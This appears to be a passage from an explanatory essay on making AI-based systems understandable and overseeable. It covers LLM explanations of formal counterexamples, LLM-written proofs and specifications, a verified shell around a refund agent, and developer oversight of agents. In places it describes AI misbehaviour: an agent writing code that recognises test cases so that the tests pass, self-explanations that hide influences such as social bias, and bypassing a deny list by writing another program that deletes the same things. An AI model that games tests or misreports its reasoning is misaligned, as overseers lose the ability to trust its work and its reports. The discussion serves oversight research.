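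In another benchmark, a generator receives a distance and produces a picture of a vehicle that far ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks whether the two distances agree. The networks could agree with each other and still be wrong about real vehicles.

A readable controller needs named inputs. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, recent methods for video games get these inputs from a trained network that identifies the objects in each frame. A rule such as "brake if a pedestrian is ahead" is then readable, but the controller still relies on a network to detect the pedestrian.

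Engineers can at least state the assumption explicitly, for example that the network misses a pedestrian in at most 1% of pictures. They can test this on pictures that people have labelled, which makes human judgement the working definition of a pedestrian. If the formal model treats misses as independent, three in a row have a probability of at most one in a million. But if the network misses someone because of a dark coat, it will probably miss them in the next two pictures as well, and the real probability could be close to 1%, up to 10,000 times higher. Engineers therefore need to measure how often the network misses the same person several times in a row, in the conditions in which the car will drive.

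## Language models and agents as components

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Large ones have billions of parameters, far more than the networks researchers can compute formal explanations for. How much this limits a system's perspicuity depends on what the model is used for. The model can put explications into plain language, write code that people check before using it, choose a running system's next action, or give reasons for its own output.

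### Putting explications into plain language

Language models can explain counterexamples to people who cannot read them. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes early experiments by Moreira and Campos aimed at giving designers such explanations. *ModelWisdom* (2026) presents a tool that summarises parts of a formal model in words and links each step to the corresponding code.

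The retelling can be wrong even if every event in it is in the trace. Given the trace in which both of the arbiter's users keep making requests, a language model might write that user 1's repeated requests lock user 2 out. A program can test this by deleting user 1's requests after step 0 and rerunning the arbiter. User 2 still gets no grant, so the repeated requests are not the cause.

In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) used eight counterexamples from four hardware designs to test how often such errors occur. For each counterexample, they recorded in advance the step at which the design violated its specification, the signals that mattered and the kind of fault. An explanation counted as faithful only if it got all three right and made no unsupported claims about signals.

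With a simple prompt, three of the eight explanations were faithful. The model always named the right signals but gave the wrong step four times, sometimes the step where signals first diverged. With a better prompt, all six explanations tested were faithful, and the other two became faithful with hints written for those cases. But eight cases are few, and the better prompt stated the step at which the specification failed, so the model no longer had to find it. Writing the hints also required knowing part of the answer.

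Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, had a model translate 1,242 steps of proofs written for the proof checker Lean. The model filled in sentence templates. One author judged over 80% of the results correct, compared with about 50% without the templates. But false statements were more common with the templates, so the improvement came from fewer defects of other kinds.

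A language model's explanations also depend on the input it receives. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree to imitate an agent in a search-and-rescue game, then gave GPT-4 the path through the tree that led to an action. For agents that explored first and had a long-term goal, the explanations identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases, compared with 8 of 20 when GPT-4 received recorded states and actions instead of the path. For agents that cleared rubble first, the choice of input made little difference (14 and 15 of 20). Lay participants, who most need plain-language explanations, struggled to spot invented facts in them.

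Designers should not use a language model to guess the reasons for a system's decisions if a program can compute them. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) compared language models with a program that derived reasons for a robot's decisions from a causal model. The language models were slower and less often correct.

Readers tend to like written explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Martens and colleagues in which lay users found a written story more convincing than SHAP scores alone in 93% of cases. The stories also tended to improve their understanding of the system. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether adding a written explanation to the scores helped to predict a system's behaviour, and found no clear benefit. Accuracy was 58% with both and 53% with the scores alone,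 a difference that chance could easily explain. The judges in this test were language models, so it is weak evidence about people.

Some developers check a language model's written explanations by measuring coverage. In *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical explanations, the text covered factors that carried 94% of the weight in the SHAP scores. Measuring coverage detects omissions but would not detect an invented reason. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) has the writing model revise its text after feedback on faithfulness errors. A stricter check is possible where a formal model exists. The language model states its claimed cause in a fixed format, such as "r1 at step 0", and a program tests that claim. Someone still has to check that the sentence shown to the reader makes the same claim.

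### Writing code and proofs

A program written by a language model can run without the model. Engineers can read, test and reject the code before anyone relies on it. The model can stay opaque as long as these checks don't depend on trusting it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company worked with Theorem, a formal methods firm, and had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, so they turned the expected result into a specification for every possible input.

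According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 compiled test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The project took a few weeks. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs, which assume that the programs are single-threaded and rely on a model of the Linux system and the processor.

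Claude also found and repaired bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions one in the library libexpat, where certain inputs made the program write beyond the memory set aside for them. Claude also proved a stronger property of the Linux kernel's zlib compression code, that it conforms to the published description of the format.

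The proofs come to about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Nobody will read them or needs to, because the checker verifies them. As a result, they explain nothing to a person, unlike the arbiter's invariant, which a reader can check in a minute. A programmer who wants to change the code still has to work out how it functions, and she cannot learn from the proof why the code's author chose that design.

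The specification is easy to understand in this case because it requires so little. An accounting program that recorded every payment twice could satisfy it, as long as the program never crashed. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, which break the implicit rules for how software should work but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To rule out duplicate records, somebody would have to add the rules of bookkeeping to the specification, which would make it longer and harder to read.

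*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how a specification can go wrong when a language model writes it. In one experiment it cites, researchers gave a model the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model's formal version required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A checker would accept the proof, and only a reader who understood the specification would see that the proof was worthless.

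The formal model can also describe the wrong system. In another test that Tolmach and Klaus cite, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data in agreement. Its answer was essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, and it passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Anthropic's project avoided that problem by working on the compiled programs themselves. Even then, a verified program can fail because of the software that runs it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in the runtime system that executed a verified program.

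Engineers can test a specification by inserting faults into the code and checking whether the specification catches them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had a model write specifications for seven hardware designs, inserted 20 small faults at a time, and sent the specification back for revision if it missed too many. For six designs, the final specification caught at least 90% of the valid faults. For a memory controller it caught only 37%, partly because some faults had no visible effect within the number of steps the proof covered. This test would have shown that the no-crash specification was weak, since code that doubled a payment would still satisfy it, but it cannot reveal a missing requirement if none of the inserted faults violates that requirement.

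### Choosing actions at run time

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it choose steps and carry them out with tools, such as editing files or sending payments. Engineers cannot inspect its decisions in advance, but they can surround it with ordinary software that they can inspect.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A program between the model and the shop's accounts, the shell, has four parts:

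- Plan: before acting, the model writes down its intended steps, such as reading the order, checking the delivery and then deciding.
- Permitted actions: the shell can read an order, refund it or refer the case to an employee, and does nothing else.
- Contracts: each tool has conditions that must hold before and after its use. A refund requires an order that nobody has refunded yet and an amount no higher than the price, and afterwards the order must be marked as refunded.
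- Log: the shell records everything the model received and requested, including refused requests, along with the results, times and software versions.

This shell can have a formal model even though the language model has none. A model checker can then prove that the shell prevents specified harms, such as refunding an order twice, even if the agent may request any action at any moment. It can't prove that the agent will do good work, such as giving a refund to every customer entitled to one, because the agent might refer every case to an employee.

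After a disputed refund, an auditor could use the four parts as follows:

| Part | What she can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| plan | what the agent announced, and where it departed from that | whether the plan influenced its choices |
| permitted actions | what else it could have done | why it did not do that |
| contracts | that the refund met the conditions | whether the conditions were sensible |
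| log | what information the agent had when it acted | which of this information mattered |

To help answer the last question, she can apply the but-for test. If the customer wrote that the parcel was empty, she removes that message from the recorded input and runs the same model again. A language model's output usually varies by chance, so she needs many runs. Suppose the agent grants the refund in 90 of 100 runs with the message and in 20 of 100 without it. The message then made the refund much more likely, although the agent might have granted it anyway. She needs the original version of the model, and if the changed input leads the agent to make a request that is not in the log, she also has to simulate the shop's answer.

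### How developers oversee agents

Real oversight is usually less orderly. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. All of them used software agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, wrote standing instructions, agreed on plans with the agent and divided the work into small tasks. One kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings. A deny list is weaker than a list of permitted actions because it allows everything that nobody thought to forbid. For example, blocking one delete command achieves little if the agent may run any program it writes, because it can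 write another program that deletes the same things.

Participants in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched an agent at work, and most never looked at its reasoning unless prompted. Those who did intervene found it hard to get an agent back on course, and usually had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The researchers suspect that monitoring seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small.

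Most of the interviews concerned review after the work was done. One developer approved every line, because colleagues relied on him or her to know exactly how the code worked. Others found the code hard to follow because they had not written it, and one spent a long time trying to change something as small as a font size. After each correction they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts too. To save time, the developers used four shortcuts:

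| Shortcut | When it misleads |
|---|---|
| treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | the agent departs from the plan |
| treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | the tests leave out a case |
| skimming code, reasons and summaries | the error is small or the summary omits it |
| trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | the agent is wrong and the developer cannot tell |

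Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is fair, but some of the shortcuts need not rest on trust. A run-time monitor could compare the action log with the agreed plan and report every departure, which would make the plan a much better guide to what happened. Work in an unfamiliar subject is harder to check. One developer said that every line of code "looked legit" in a feature they had shipped in a programming language learned within the past month.

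The study describes what some skilled users did, but does not measure how common each practice is or how many errors it let through. Most participants worked for well-funded technology firms and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Oversight is probably harder when users have less expertise or agents work alone for longer.

### Models that explain themselves

A user can also ask an agent why it did something. In Bohlender and Köhl's terms, the agent is self-explainable if its answer carries information about what produced its behaviour. But a language model can write a plausible reason even when that reason played no part in its behaviour.

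*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compares the factors that a model's explanation presents as influential with those that actually influenced its answer. To identify the actual influences, a second model changes one factor in the question, such as a person's sex, while keeping the text realistic. If the answer changes but the explanation never mentions sex, the explanation has omitted an influential factor. The paper reports some explanations that hid the influence of social bias and others that were misleading about which medical evidence had influenced the answer.

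Other researchers have asked models to change an input so that the model's own answer would change. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), the answer often stayed the same. Such a model can give a fluent contrastive explanation that is wrong about its own behaviour. Larger models seem to do better. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) tested 75 models and found that faithfulness improved with model size and task performance.

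That trend depends on how one measures faithfulness, which is disputed. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited models so that it was known which of two explanations was faithful, then checked whether existing measures could identify it. Every measure they tested often did no better than chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still treats validating such measures as an open problem, because nobody can directly observe the process that an explanation is supposed to describe.

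An auditor can still use a model's stated reason as a hypothesis. If the refund agent's explanation cites the message about the empty parcel, she knows which message to remove first. Only the repeated runs count as evidence. Repeating the runs is slower than reading the explanation, but it also works when the explanation is missing or false.

### Is an explicit shell enough?

Some developers see no need to understand the model. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues looks only at the plan and the result and says, "I don't care what it does in between." Another would treat the source code as a black box if the tests captured exactly what the designers wanted.

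That position is reasonable when a harmful outcome can be defined by the actions that lead to it. Preventing double refunds doesn't require understanding how the model works, and a proof about the shell remains valid if the shop replaces the model. The shell would still be necessary even if the model were understood, since an auditor would need the log to find out which refunds the model had made.

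The opposing argument is that an agent can produce the right output for the wrong reason. If its task is to make tests pass, it might write code that recognises the test cases and fails on everything else, as doped cars recognised the official test drive. Engineers can keep some tests secret and prevent the agent from editing the others. But tests and logs cover only situations that have occurred, and two models with identical records may behave differently in a new one. Knowing the models' internals could help engineers predict that difference.

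The shell is weakest when the permitted action is to write something. An agent that advises patients may need only a tool for sending messages. No one can write a contract that separates good medical advice from harmful advice in every case, just as no one can define a pedestrian in pixels. The log would record each message, but a patient might follow harmful advice before anyone checked the log.

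Understanding the internals would be most valuable in such cases, but current methods don't yet provide it for large language models. For now, engineers can give an agent wide freedom where the shell can block or reverse the harm. Elsewhere, they should have the agent draft the message and let a competent person decide whether to send it, preferably someone who has formed an opinion before reading the draft.
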